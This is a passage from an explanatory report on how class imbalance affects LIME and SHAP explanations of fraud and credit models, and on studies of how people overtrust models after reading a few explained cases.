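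Explanations of ordinary cases can reveal a flaw only if it also affects those cases. The software version affects how the model scores ordinary payments, so their explanations can reveal that the model uses it. The bad model's failure to use the new-phone signal has no effect on an ordinary payment's score. If a flaw is visible in 22% of explanations, the upper limit for "Posting", a reader who sees 20 random cases has a 99.3% chance of seeing it at least once. If it is visible in 0.1%, the chance is 2.0%.

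Garreau and von Luxburg discuss a model of the risk of death from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them faster. They suggest that someone could discover this by examining a few cases with an explanation method. That is plausible if those cases include patients with asthma. Explanations for other patients would show at most a small contribution from not having asthma, and the rarer asthma is in the data, the smaller that contribution would be.

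The flaws that Ribeiro and colleagues used to test LIME were common in the data. Besides the newsgroup posts, they ran simulations on product reviews with ten added misleading features. Each feature appeared in 10% of the training reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so the average review contained between one and two of them. Their husky-and-wolf classifier relied on snow, which was in the background of every training picture of a wolf. These tests are good evidence that explanations can expose a widespread flaw, but little evidence that they can expose one that affects one payment in a thousand.

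Sensible explanations of ordinary cases can still justify some extra confidence, because they make it less likely that the model often relies on bad reasons. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her model is good, a 25% chance that it relies on a shortcut visible in 22% of explanations, and a 25% chance that it ignores a signal found in 0.1% of payments. After she sees sensible explanations for 20 random cases, the shortcut is almost ruled out, and her probability that the model is good should rise to about 67%. Another 20 would barely change it, because they would probably not include a payment with the rare signal. If she had started with 10% for the shortcut and 40% for the ignored signal, her probability after the first 20 cases would have risen only to about 56%.

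## How class imbalance affects the explanations themselves

The calculations in the last section mostly assumed that LIME and SHAP explanations were accurate, which is harder to justify when the data contain few minority cases. Imbalance can affect an explanation through the background data that SHAP compares a case with, the model's training data, and the altered copies of a case that LIME uses to fit its simple model.

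Most researchers who study this measure stability, but they define it differently. Some alter a case slightly and check whether its explanation changes. Others explain the same case twice with the same model, so any difference must come from the explanation method. Others retrain the model on a new sample and compare explanations from the two versions. Those explanations may differ only because the model has changed, and both may be faithful. High stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a method that gave the same explanation for every case would be perfectly stable.

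### SHAP's background data

If the bank picks 100 random payments as background data, there is an 82% chance that none of them is fraudulent. In that case, SHAP explains every payment, including fraudulent ones, by comparing it with legitimate payments only.

In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), Liu, Ning and colleagues tested whether changing the class balance of the background data would improve SHAP explanations. They trained a neural network to predict death from 21 variables, using the intensive-care records of 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died in hospital. They then computed SHAP values twice, first with deaths making up 8.8% of the background data and then with deaths making up 50%.

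The most and least important variables stayed much the same. With the original background, however, the researchers marked 14 points on the SHAP plot that did not fit the overall pattern, such as a patient whose age affected the score in the opposite direction from the general trend. Balancing the background removed 11 of them, and also balancing the set of patients whose predictions were explained removed two more. The researchers concluded that the last point, from a patient with an extremely high chloride level, was probably a real outlier.

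This is weaker evidence of a fault in SHAP than it may seem, because a neural network may treat age differently in different patients, so a point that departs from the trend can be correct. Liu and colleagues also found that new models built from the top-ranked variables generally predicted better when the ranking came from balanced data. This suggests the ranking is useful for choosing variables, but it does not show that the explanations describe the original network more faithfully.

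They also argue that an imbalanced background probably overestimates SHAP values for minority cases. It does tend to make them larger, since a dying patient differs more from a group of mostly survivors than from a mixed group. But the larger values are not necessarily wrong, because they come from comparing the patient with typical patients rather than with a group in which half died.

For fraud, the second comparison can be more useful. Suppose 6% of the bank's frauds have the new-phone signal, which appears in 0.1% of all payments. In a background with equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, about 3% would have it. In the good model, the signal's contribution for a supermarket payment without it would be 4 × (0 − 0.03), or −0.12, compared with −0.004 before. On the earlier chart, the signal's bar would grow from 0.4 mm to 12 mm, although other bars would change too. In the bad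 model, the signal's contribution would still be zero.

Balancing the background also reduces the chance that the warning sign is missing from all 100 background payments, from 90% to about 4%. The bank can therefore make a rare warning sign visible in explanations of ordinary payments, provided it has enough known frauds and the reader understands that the base value no longer represents average traffic.

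### Resampling the training data

Many developers balance the training data instead. SMOTE, a common method, creates synthetic minority cases by picking points between a real minority case and one of its nearest minority neighbours. To balance the bank's 100,000 payments, it would have to create 99,600 synthetic frauds from 200 real ones, or 498 for each. Basic SMOTE can also produce impossible values, such as 0.4 in a field that uses 1 or 0 to record whether someone added the card to a new phone.

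Even the simplest resampling changes an explanation. If the bank duplicates frauds until they make up half the data, a well-specified logistic regression keeps roughly the same weights, but every score rises by ln(99,800 / 200), or 6.2. The supermarket payment's score rises from −7.8 to −1.6, and its apparent probability of fraud rises from 0.04% to 17%. With the original payments as background, SHAP would return the same contributions as before, but the base value would rise from −6.0 to +0.2. If the bank used the resampled data as background, the contributions would change too.

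Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, compared explanations with and without SMOTE on three business datasets. In these datasets, 26.5% of 7,043 telephone customers cancelled, 30% of 1,000 people were bad credit risks, and 16.1% of 1,470 employees left their jobs. They trained four types of tree-based model on each dataset and used SHAP to explain 100 random test cases per model. For each case, they also explained 20 copies with small random changes to the numerical features, typically about 3%.

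Their measure, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), is

CIES = max(0, 1 − D / S)

Here S is the weighted size of the original contributions, and D is the weighted average change across the copies. The largest contribution has twice the weight of the second and three times that of the third. A score of 1 means nothing changed. For the supermarket payment, suppose the familiar shop's contribution went from −0.9 to −0.7 in every copy, and the usual amount's went from −0.6 to −0.8. The top two reasons would swap places, and the score would be 0.78.

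SMOTE lowered the average score in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Many of the differences were small, and the paper's own figures for the same combination can differ by about two percentage points between tables. The clearest effect was in the employee data. The accuracy and F1 scores also imply how many of the 47 leavers in the test set each model caught:

| Model | Leavers caught, original data | CIES, original data | Leavers caught, SMOTE | CIES, SMOTE |
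|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5 | 0.936 | 11 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 13 | 0.808 | 15 | 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 12 | 0.936 | 15 | 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 10 | 0.961 | 13 | 0.867 |

After SMOTE, all four models caught more leavers but gave less stable explanations. The random forest trained on the original data missed about nine in ten leavers, yet its explanations were among the most stable. A manager who took stability as a sign of quality would have preferred it to the SMOTE version, which caught twice as many leavers.

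The experiment cannot separate SMOTE's effect on the model from its effect on the reference cases SHAP uses for comparison. Văduva and colleagues gave SHAP's tree explainer only the trained model, so it took its reference from the training cases recorded in the trees, including the synthetic ones. They also did not report separate scores for leavers, who would make up only about 16 of 100 random test cases. The minority shares of 16% to 30% are far higher than the rates in card fraud.

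### Training on fewer minority cases

In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) made training data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 increasingly imbalanced. LIME and SHAP explanations both became less stable as defaults became rarer, and two open credit datasets gave similar results. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), which turns interpretable credit models into short readable rules, cites this finding when discussing the limits of explaining a model after training.

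Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended the test from random forests and XGBoost to logistic regression and neural networks. They used four public datasets of 1,000 to 112,915 loans and varied the share of defaults in the training data from 1% to 30% without changing its size. At each default rate, they drew 25 training sets, trained the models on each, and compared how LIME and SHAP ranked the features on test data.

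One study of loan defaults focused mainly on models that minimise financial losses instead of treating all errors equally. These models saved money but gave significantly less stable explanations than ordinary models, especially when defaults were rare. One likely reason is that they give large loans more influence. In the study, missing a default costs 75% of the loan, so a single default on €50,000 counts as much as ten on €5,000. A fraud model that weights payments by amount could have the same problem.

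The training set stayed the same size, so a lower default rate also meant fewer defaults to learn from. With 1,000 loans, a 30% rate gives 300 defaults and a 1% rate gives 10. In a logistic regression with weak effects, the standard error of a weight is proportional to 1 / √(N p(1 − p)), where N is the number of loans and p the default rate. Lowering the rate from 30% to 1% therefore makes the standard error about 4.6 times as large if N is fixed. But 100,000 loans with a 1% default rate would give a smaller standard error than 1,000 loans with a 30% rate. A large card issuer with many thousands of known frauds may therefore have much more stable explanations than these experiments suggest, even if fraud is rarer.

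The credit and SMOTE results need not conflict, because the experiments measured different kinds of stability. Chen and colleagues and Ballegeer and colleagues varied the training data and found that imbalance made explanations less stable. Văduva and colleagues kept each model fixed and altered the cases, and found that balancing the employee data with SMOTE made explanations less stable. SMOTE could make explanations more consistent between training runs and still make them more sensitive to small changes in a case. It also adds no new real minority cases, so it cannot replace the information lost when there are only ten defaults.

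Settling this would require applying both tests to the same models and reporting the results by class. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that the field lacks standard methods for evaluating stability, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

### LIME around a rare case

LIME has a further problem with minority cases, because very few of its copies may resemble them. Suppose a model gives a payment a 90% probability of fraud if the card is on a new phone and the purchase is abroad, and close to zero otherwise. If 0.1% of payments involve a new phone and 2% are abroad, then on average about five of LIME's 5,000 copies will have the new phone, 100 will be abroad, and 0.1 will have both features.

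LIME includes the original payment among the copies. In about nine runs out of ten, the original is the only copy with both features, so the weight for the new phone depends almost entirely on it. In most of the remaining runs, one other copy also has both features, which raises that weight by roughly half. Running LIME again on the same payment and model could therefore give the analyst a noticeably different explanation. With 500,000 copies, about ten would have both features, and the explanation would vary less between runs.

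*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposed measures for detecting this kind of variation and applied them to credit risk. The problem also occurs on balanced data, but LIME has less information to use when a case has a rare combination of features.

Random copies can also be unrealistic. In their frost study, Vascotto and colleagues compared two ways of making copies. One added random noise to each weather variable, and the other mixed in a small amount of a similar real case. They measured how well the feature ranking for the original case agreed with the rankings for its copies. Random noise reduced agreement for both classes, but more for frost.

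With the more realistic copies, average agreement on frost cases ranged from 76.8% to 97.7%, depending on the explanation method. The model has eight features, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 97.6% agreement, and swapping the first and fourth gives 78.6%. At the top of this range, the explanations hardly changed, even though the network's F1 score for frost was only 0.51. The study discarded copies whose predicted class changed, which probably made the explanations look more stable.

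These results apply only indirectly to LIME and SHAP. Vascotto and colleagues left both out because earlier work had found them unstable, and instead tested methods that trace a neural network's output back to its inputs. They also did not vary the share of frost in the data, so they cannot say how much of the difference between the classes comes from frost being rare and how much from it being harder to predict.

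### Fidelity by class and by demographic group

Fidelity measures how closely the simple model in an explanation reproduces the original model's outputs. Like accuracy, it can be high on average even when the simple model fails on a minority of cases. The bank's model labels 99,900 of 100,000 payments legitimate, so a simple model that labels every payment legitimate would match it on 99.9% of payments, but on none of the 100 that the bank's model flags.

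The best-known measurements of such gaps concern demographic groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity by sex or race in data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For each dataset, they calculated how far LIME's fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity fell below the average. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points. It was largest for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. A logistic regression on the same data had a gap of 2.0 points.

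SHAP showed no gap when it used all the features. This follows from its additive design, so it is little evidence that SHAP assigns contributions to the right features. When the researchers limited explanations to fewer features, as many applications do for readability, SHAP showed gaps too.

A class is an outcome, such as fraud, while a demographic group is a set of people, such as cardholders over 70. A dataset can be balanced in one and imbalanced in the other, for example with equal numbers of men and women but very few frauds. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, and balancing the groups in the training data did not eliminate the gaps in explanation quality. The law student and intensive-care datasets both had strong class imbalance, but LIME's gap for the neural network was 21.4 points in one and 0.8 in the other.

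Class imbalance therefore cannot explain the size of these gaps by itself. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest it may be a factor, particularly if it differs between groups, but leave the question to future work. The bank could easily apply their method to fraud by reporting fidelity separately for the payments a model flags and those it passes. It should also report fidelity separately for known missed frauds, because the average for passed payments would otherwise hide them.

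### An unstable explanation seen once

An unstable explanation can look normal. One run of LIME might list the familiar shop as the main reason for passing the supermarket payment, and the next might list the usual amount. Both reasons are sensible, so someone who sees only one list cannot tell that its order was largely due to chance.

Văduva and colleagues argue that managers who receive inconsistent explanations will distrust the system. That could protect a bank from overtrust, but only if managers see the inconsistency. In the employee data, individual scores for LightGBM after SMOTE ranged from 0 to 0.89, so some explanations changed completely after small changes to the case. A manager who read one explanation per employee would not see this. She could check by making several small changes to the numbers in each case and seeing whether the main reasons stay the same.

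This check is easy to run, but it would do little to expose the bank's missed frauds. Ordinary cases make up nearly all of a random sample, and if the frost results carry over to payments, their explanations are also less fragile than those of rare cases.

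## How people judge a whole model from a few explained cases

A manager who has read 20 sensible explanations still has to judge the whole model from them. A small random sample should barely change a careful estimate of recall, so calculation gives her little help. Researchers have measured several habits that people rely on in similar situations. None of their experiments used a model that detects anything as rare as card fraud, so applying the results to the bank is an inference.

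### The feeling of understanding

People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their own knowledge lower once they had tried to put it into words. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing feel they understand the whole. A SHAP explanation breaks a prediction into parts, so it could easily have this effect.

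Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested how people judge a whole model from a few explained cases. Most participants had no practical experience of AI. They played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. Participants could call up another 16 requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers did it alone.

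At several stages, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of individual values and how features interact.

| Stage just completed | Average rating, with moderator | Average rating, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
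| Explored the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Took a test on the model's predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, such as which of five ranges the model's prediction for a new borrower would fall into. The moderated group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing, so both groups had learned something, though they had overestimated how much. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

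Many participants in the moderated group lowered their ratings after writing down how the model works. They had explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes on average. The crowd workers had spent 3.8 minutes, and most stayed confident until they saw their scores. A manager who reads a few explanations between meetings is probably more like the crowd workers, and nobody is likely to test her afterwards.

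The study does not show how much of the overconfidence came from the explanations. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any, and the later rise of 0.42 could partly reflect the extra time they spent with the model. A control group that took the same test after seeing only predictions would have helped to settle this. The ratings also measure how well participants felt they understood the model, not how reliable they thought it was, and someone can feel she understands a model and still think it is a poor one.

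Chromik and colleagues' 16 cases were also much more varied than a random sample of payments. They took four from each cell of the confusion matrix, so the model had misclassified half of them. At the bank, 96.5% of random samples of 20 payments contain no misclassifications. This could matter because most of the six participants who thought aloud let single outliers guide their reasoning. One of them realized that the features interact after seeing an unusually strong effect. A manager who sees 20 ordinary payments has few such outliers to make her doubt her first theory, so she may feel that she understands the model for longer.

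Explanations that are easy to read may make this worse. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements about information the explanations gave and information they left out. People understood feature importance and pictures of the model's decision surface best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that information was missing. The study mainly looked at people drawing conclusions about single cases from a description of the whole model. The manager reasons from single cases to the whole model, so this is only indirect evidence about her.

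### Data scientists and their plots

Professionals can also miss problems when they use interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. Participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

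In one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. Another saw the jump and accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The explanation was faithful, since the model had learned to treat 38 as special, but this participant took it as a reason to accept an error in the data.

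In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score in a local explanation meant, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand the score at all. Many thought it was the model's prediction or the true label. A manager who makes the same mistake with the supermarket payment might read the −0.9 next to the familiar shop as a very low risk of fraud.

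Kaur and colleagues also gave about half of the survey participants plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows they paid some attention to the content. But their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw the correct plots. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it.

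Some participants justified approving the model simply because it came with clear charts, and others cited intuition from earlier projects. Everyone in the survey saw explanations, including plots of the whole model, so the results cannot show how many would have approved it without any explanations. They do suggest that doubts about the reasons behind a model's predictions may not change a decision to use it.

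### Rare events in small samples

In the 2004 paper *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how people learn about rare outcomes by asking 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click drew one outcome from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted, and typically stopped after about 15 clicks in total.

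One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. When the same amounts were gains, 48% of those who read the probabilities took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who clicked. The rare outcome, whether good or bad, therefore had less influence on people who learned from experience. Each percentage comes from only about 25 students, but the differences are large.

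Part of the effect is luck, because someone who clicks eight times on the gamble has a 43% chance of never seeing the loss. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this kind of sampling error could explain the results even if people don't neglect the rare outcomes they have seen. The dispute hardly affects the bank, because a missed fraud is about 70 times rarer than the students' 10% loss, and a manager who reads 20 random payments usually won't see one.

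The bank's manager also differs from the students in two ways. She knows that fraud exists and may know roughly how common it is, whereas a student who never drew the loss had no way to know that it existed. This knowledge could protect her if she remembers it while reading. But she may not recognise a missed fraud even if her sample contains one, while the students saw the outcome of every draw.

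The frauds that the model catches are rare too. A random sample of 20 payments contains one only 1.2% of the time, so the manager has usually seen the model neither catch nor miss a fraud. Underweighting rare events would make her give fraud too little importance in her overall verdict, but it would not by itself make her think that recall is high. She would also have to assume that the model handles fraud as well as it handles the payments she has seen.

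### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses can affect how they use it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects, such as someone cutting a carrot. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed a set of rules in 30 videos. Four rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong.

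About half of the students started with the model's strengths, and the rest with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer and what the model had detected in them. By the end, everyone had worked through the same rules.

Students who started with the model's strengths judged significantly more rules incorrectly, which the researchers attribute to relying too much on the tool. The effect was modest, with the order explaining about 6% of the variation in errors that other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.058). Students who started with the weaknesses underestimated the model's accuracy on the things it recognised well.

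Explanations made no significant difference to the number of errors, so they neither caused nor removed the order effect. Afterwards, the students had to predict whether the model would match certain video frames to a search. They were right 59.9% of the time if they had seen explanations and 60.1% if they had not, where guessing would give 50%. Yet those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

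This result comes close to the suspected illusion, and unlike Chromik's study, this one had a comparison group without explanations. The explanations made people surer that they knew how the model would behave without making them any better at predicting it. However, the students rated confidence in their own predictions rather than trust in the model, and someone who is too sure that she can predict a model may still expect it to do badly.

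The tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches, and the list of non-matches was usually longer. Students could find false alarms by watching a few matches, but they had to search the longer list for activities the model had missed. Nourani and colleagues expect that students overlooked many of these misses. They suspect this is why the groups did not differ in how accurately they judged the model's weaknesses, though they did not measure how many misses students overlooked. Missed fraud is similarly hard to find at the bank, where the corresponding lists hold 100 flagged payments and 99,900 passed ones.

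A manager who reviews random payments will almost always see the model's strengths first. On average, she would reach the first missed fraud after about 714 cases. The students had seen all the weaknesses within about 20 minutes, yet the early successes still affected their work. The effect could be at least as strong on a manager who never sees a weakness, but the experiment varied only the order of the evidence, so it did not test this.

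Explanations can also create a bad impression. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) found in a similar video task that explanations that did not accurately reflect the model lowered users' agreement with the system and made them perform worse than people given accurate explanations or none. Giving reasons therefore does not automatically win trust, but the supermarket explanation might win it because its reasons look right.

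### Agreement with one's own judgment

People who have no information about a model's performance can still check whether it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 crowd workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. The workers made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer, without being told which answers were correct.

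Most people feel sure of their judgment on the first 20 cases. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions to agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. In every group, the model was right on 70% of the 20 cases. The workers then judged 10 harder cases, on which the model made the same predictions for every group.

In these harder cases, when the model's prediction differed from their own, workers in the high-agreement group switched to it more often than the low-agreement group did, by about half a standard deviation. Greater agreement in the first part also made workers more likely to end up with the model's answer when it was wrong. They rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable, and found it more understandable even though nobody had seen an explanation.

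Agreement can be a reasonable guide if a person's own judgments are good and the cases cover the task. But when fraud is rare, ranking models by agreement can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the manager, deciding for herself, would pass every payment in a random sample of 20. The third model in the table has the same precision as the bank's.

| Model | Payments flagged per 100,000 | Chance of agreeing with her on all 20 |
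|---|---|---|
| Labels every payment legitimate | 0 | 100% |
| The bank's model, 30% recall | 100 | 98.0% |
| A better model, 90% recall | 300 | 94.2% |

The rule that catches no fraud agrees with her most often, and the best model agrees least often. These differences are too small to matter in one short session, and one correct flag might impress her more than 19 agreements. But if she relies on agreement alone, a typical sample will give her no reason to doubt the rule.

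Explanations could let her agree with the model's reasons as well as its answers. She would have approved the supermarket payment for the same reasons the model did. If both kinds of agreement build trust, she would trust the model more after seeing 20 predictions with explanations than 20 without. Lu and Yin did not use explanations, so their experiments cannot confirm this.

Their second experiment, with 466 new workers, limits how far the result applies. After the first 20 cases, the workers learned that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The stated accuracy then affected how much they relied on the model, while the level of agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. A bank might be able to correct a manager's impression in the same way, but only with the right figure. If she learns that the model is 99.82% accurate, that figure mostly reflects the ordinary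 payments on which she already agreed with it. Learning that its recall is 30% might override her impression as effectively as the accuracy figures did in the experiment, but the experiment didn't test this.

Disagreement can also reduce reliance. The analysis of a third experiment covered 308 workers who had each seen the model disagree with most people on a few cases. Workers relied on the model less if these were cases on which people usually feel sure, but only if they had also agreed with the model on cases of that kind. The manager's agreements with the model are mostly on such cases, because ordinary payments are easy to judge. A few obvious misses might therefore reduce her trust, if she ever saw them and knew they were misses.

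### Users who know to ask for recall

One objection is that people trained in machine learning should know that accuracy misleads when one class is rare, so they will ask for recall and will not judge a fraud model by 20 ordinary payments. Someone who gets a reliable recall figure and uses it has little reason to overestimate how much fraud the model catches. Lu and Yin's second experiment gives this view some support, since people who had a performance figure stopped relying on agreement.

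In Kaur's survey, participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and rated the model lower for deployment. In the smaller study, eight of the 11 data scientists recognised that they could not use explanations of 20 misclassified cases to work out how to improve the model. Professionals can evidently see the limits of a small sample when a question prompts them to.

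However, experience was only weakly correlated (−0.27) with confidence that the model was reasonable, accounting for about 7% of the variation in confidence. The researchers had not planned this analysis. Experience also made some participants less careful, because they trusted their intuition. One participant with four years in the field saw no warning signs in the plots with rearranged feature names. Another thought the performance numbers looked good and would have deployed the model to see whether it worked.

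Even the sceptics did not always ask for the right evidence. One refused to deploy the model without a confidence interval and an overall test score. That is sensible for most models, but at the bank, the overall score could be the 99.82%. Kaur and colleagues did not study rare outcomes, so their results cannot show how many data scientists would have asked for recall on a fraud-detection model.

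The person who approves a fraud model may be a manager or an auditor who hasn't been trained to ask for its recall, the share of frauds it catches. A trained user who does ask may be told 37.5% when the true figure is 30%, because the count omits some frauds that cardholders never notice. That is still far closer to the truth than her estimate would be if she assumed the model classifies fraud as accurately as supermarket payments.

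## Whether users notice a flawed or skewed model

Several research teams have deliberately built flawed models and tested whether people noticed the flaws. Explanations lowered trust in some of these models, but in one experiment extra information about each case raised trust in a model that judged people by race and sex alone. The effect seems to depend mainly on whether the material people saw revealed the flaw.

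### Flaws in plain view

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. After seeing the same pictures with explanations, they answered the same questions again.

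| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Here the explanations lowered trust in a bad model, as their supporters hope they will. But the researchers had put both errors in the sample. The bank's model mislabels 180 payments in 100,000, so a random sample of ten payments would contain two or more errors only about once in 7,000 samples. The two misclassified pictures were also unusually informative, because each was an exception to the rule linking wolves with snow. Twelve students had suspected the background before they saw any explanation.

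Snow was also common in the sample, appearing in five of the ten pictures if they showed five of each animal. The explanations might therefore have revealed the classifier's flaw even if all ten predictions had been right, as they did with the newsgroup classifier. No group saw explanations without the errors, so the experiment did not measure how much the explanations and the errors each contributed.

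The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations in between, so some students may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They report only totals, which show that at least seven students changed their answer about trust, but not exactly how many. If exactly seven did, all towards distrust, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If nine lost trust and two gained it, the figure would be 6.5%.

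A much larger study also found that explanations can reduce trust in a bad model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) asked 818 people, mostly not experts in machine learning, to judge a model that recommends or refuses loans. Most participants saw a version that favoured men. It recommended loans for 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in the test data.

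Each participant saw seven scenarios with explanations. In the first part of the study, 438 people saw one of six chart designs, including those of LIME and SHAP. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was −0.28, so understanding accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this link. People who understood the model better saw more bias in it, and people who saw more bias trusted it less. Once the analysis controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

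Follow-up experiments support a causal link. Adding explicit numbers to a chart that had left readers to infer each feature's effect raised understanding by about 0.7 standard deviations and lowered trust by about a quarter of one. In another comparison, people shown a fairer model trusted it 0.44 standard deviations more than people shown the biased model trusted theirs. Good explanations therefore did not simply make people trust whichever model they saw.

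But the flaw was again easy to see. The researchers had searched the dataset for a man and a woman who matched on every feature except sex and received different decisions, and they used this pair in one of the seven scenarios. Sex was also one of only five features, so a reader could find it in many explanations of ordinary applicants. The new-phone signal, by contrast, appears in one payment in a thousand.

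People also know to look for sex discrimination. Kaufman and colleagues note that some participants saw even the fairer model as discriminatory because sex and age were among its features. Few managers would react that way to a list that names a familiar shop and a usual amount.

Less reassuringly, the study also found that changing only the chart design, with the same biased model, made people see less bias and raised their trust by about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more if they thought it would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one. That fits Lu and Yin's finding that people use a model's agreement with them to judge it. Every group saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted the biased model more or less without them.

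### Users who don't know what to look for

Outside an experiment, nobody arranges the cases to make a model's flaw stand out. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who do not know what might be wrong with a model in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer has to decide from explanations whether a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays is fit to use, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag on the image.

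They created such flaws by adding a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

One of their tests resembles reading explanations only for legitimate payments. They took images without the signal, explained the predictions of a flawed model and a sound one, and measured how similar the explanations looked, where 1 means identical. They call this the cause-for-concern measure, and a high value means the engineer would see no cause for concern in ordinary cases. When the signal was the tag, the measure ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 with one explanation method and from 0.32 to 0.42 with three others.

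Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods helps a user detect a tag she does not know about. The low values make this conclusion less clear, because by the researchers' own rule of thumb, such values mean that the two models' explanations were only weakly similar. But the engineer has only one model and nothing to compare it with. Two sound networks can also produce explanations that look different, so an unfamiliar pattern would not prove that her model has a fault.

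*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. But even if explanations contain the necessary information, a person still has to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants judged a classifier of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. A control condition showed only predictions. The other conditions added one of three kinds of explanation:

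- SmoothGrad highlights the parts of an image to which the prediction is most sensitive.
- TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes.
- Influence functions rank the training images that most affected the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
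|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

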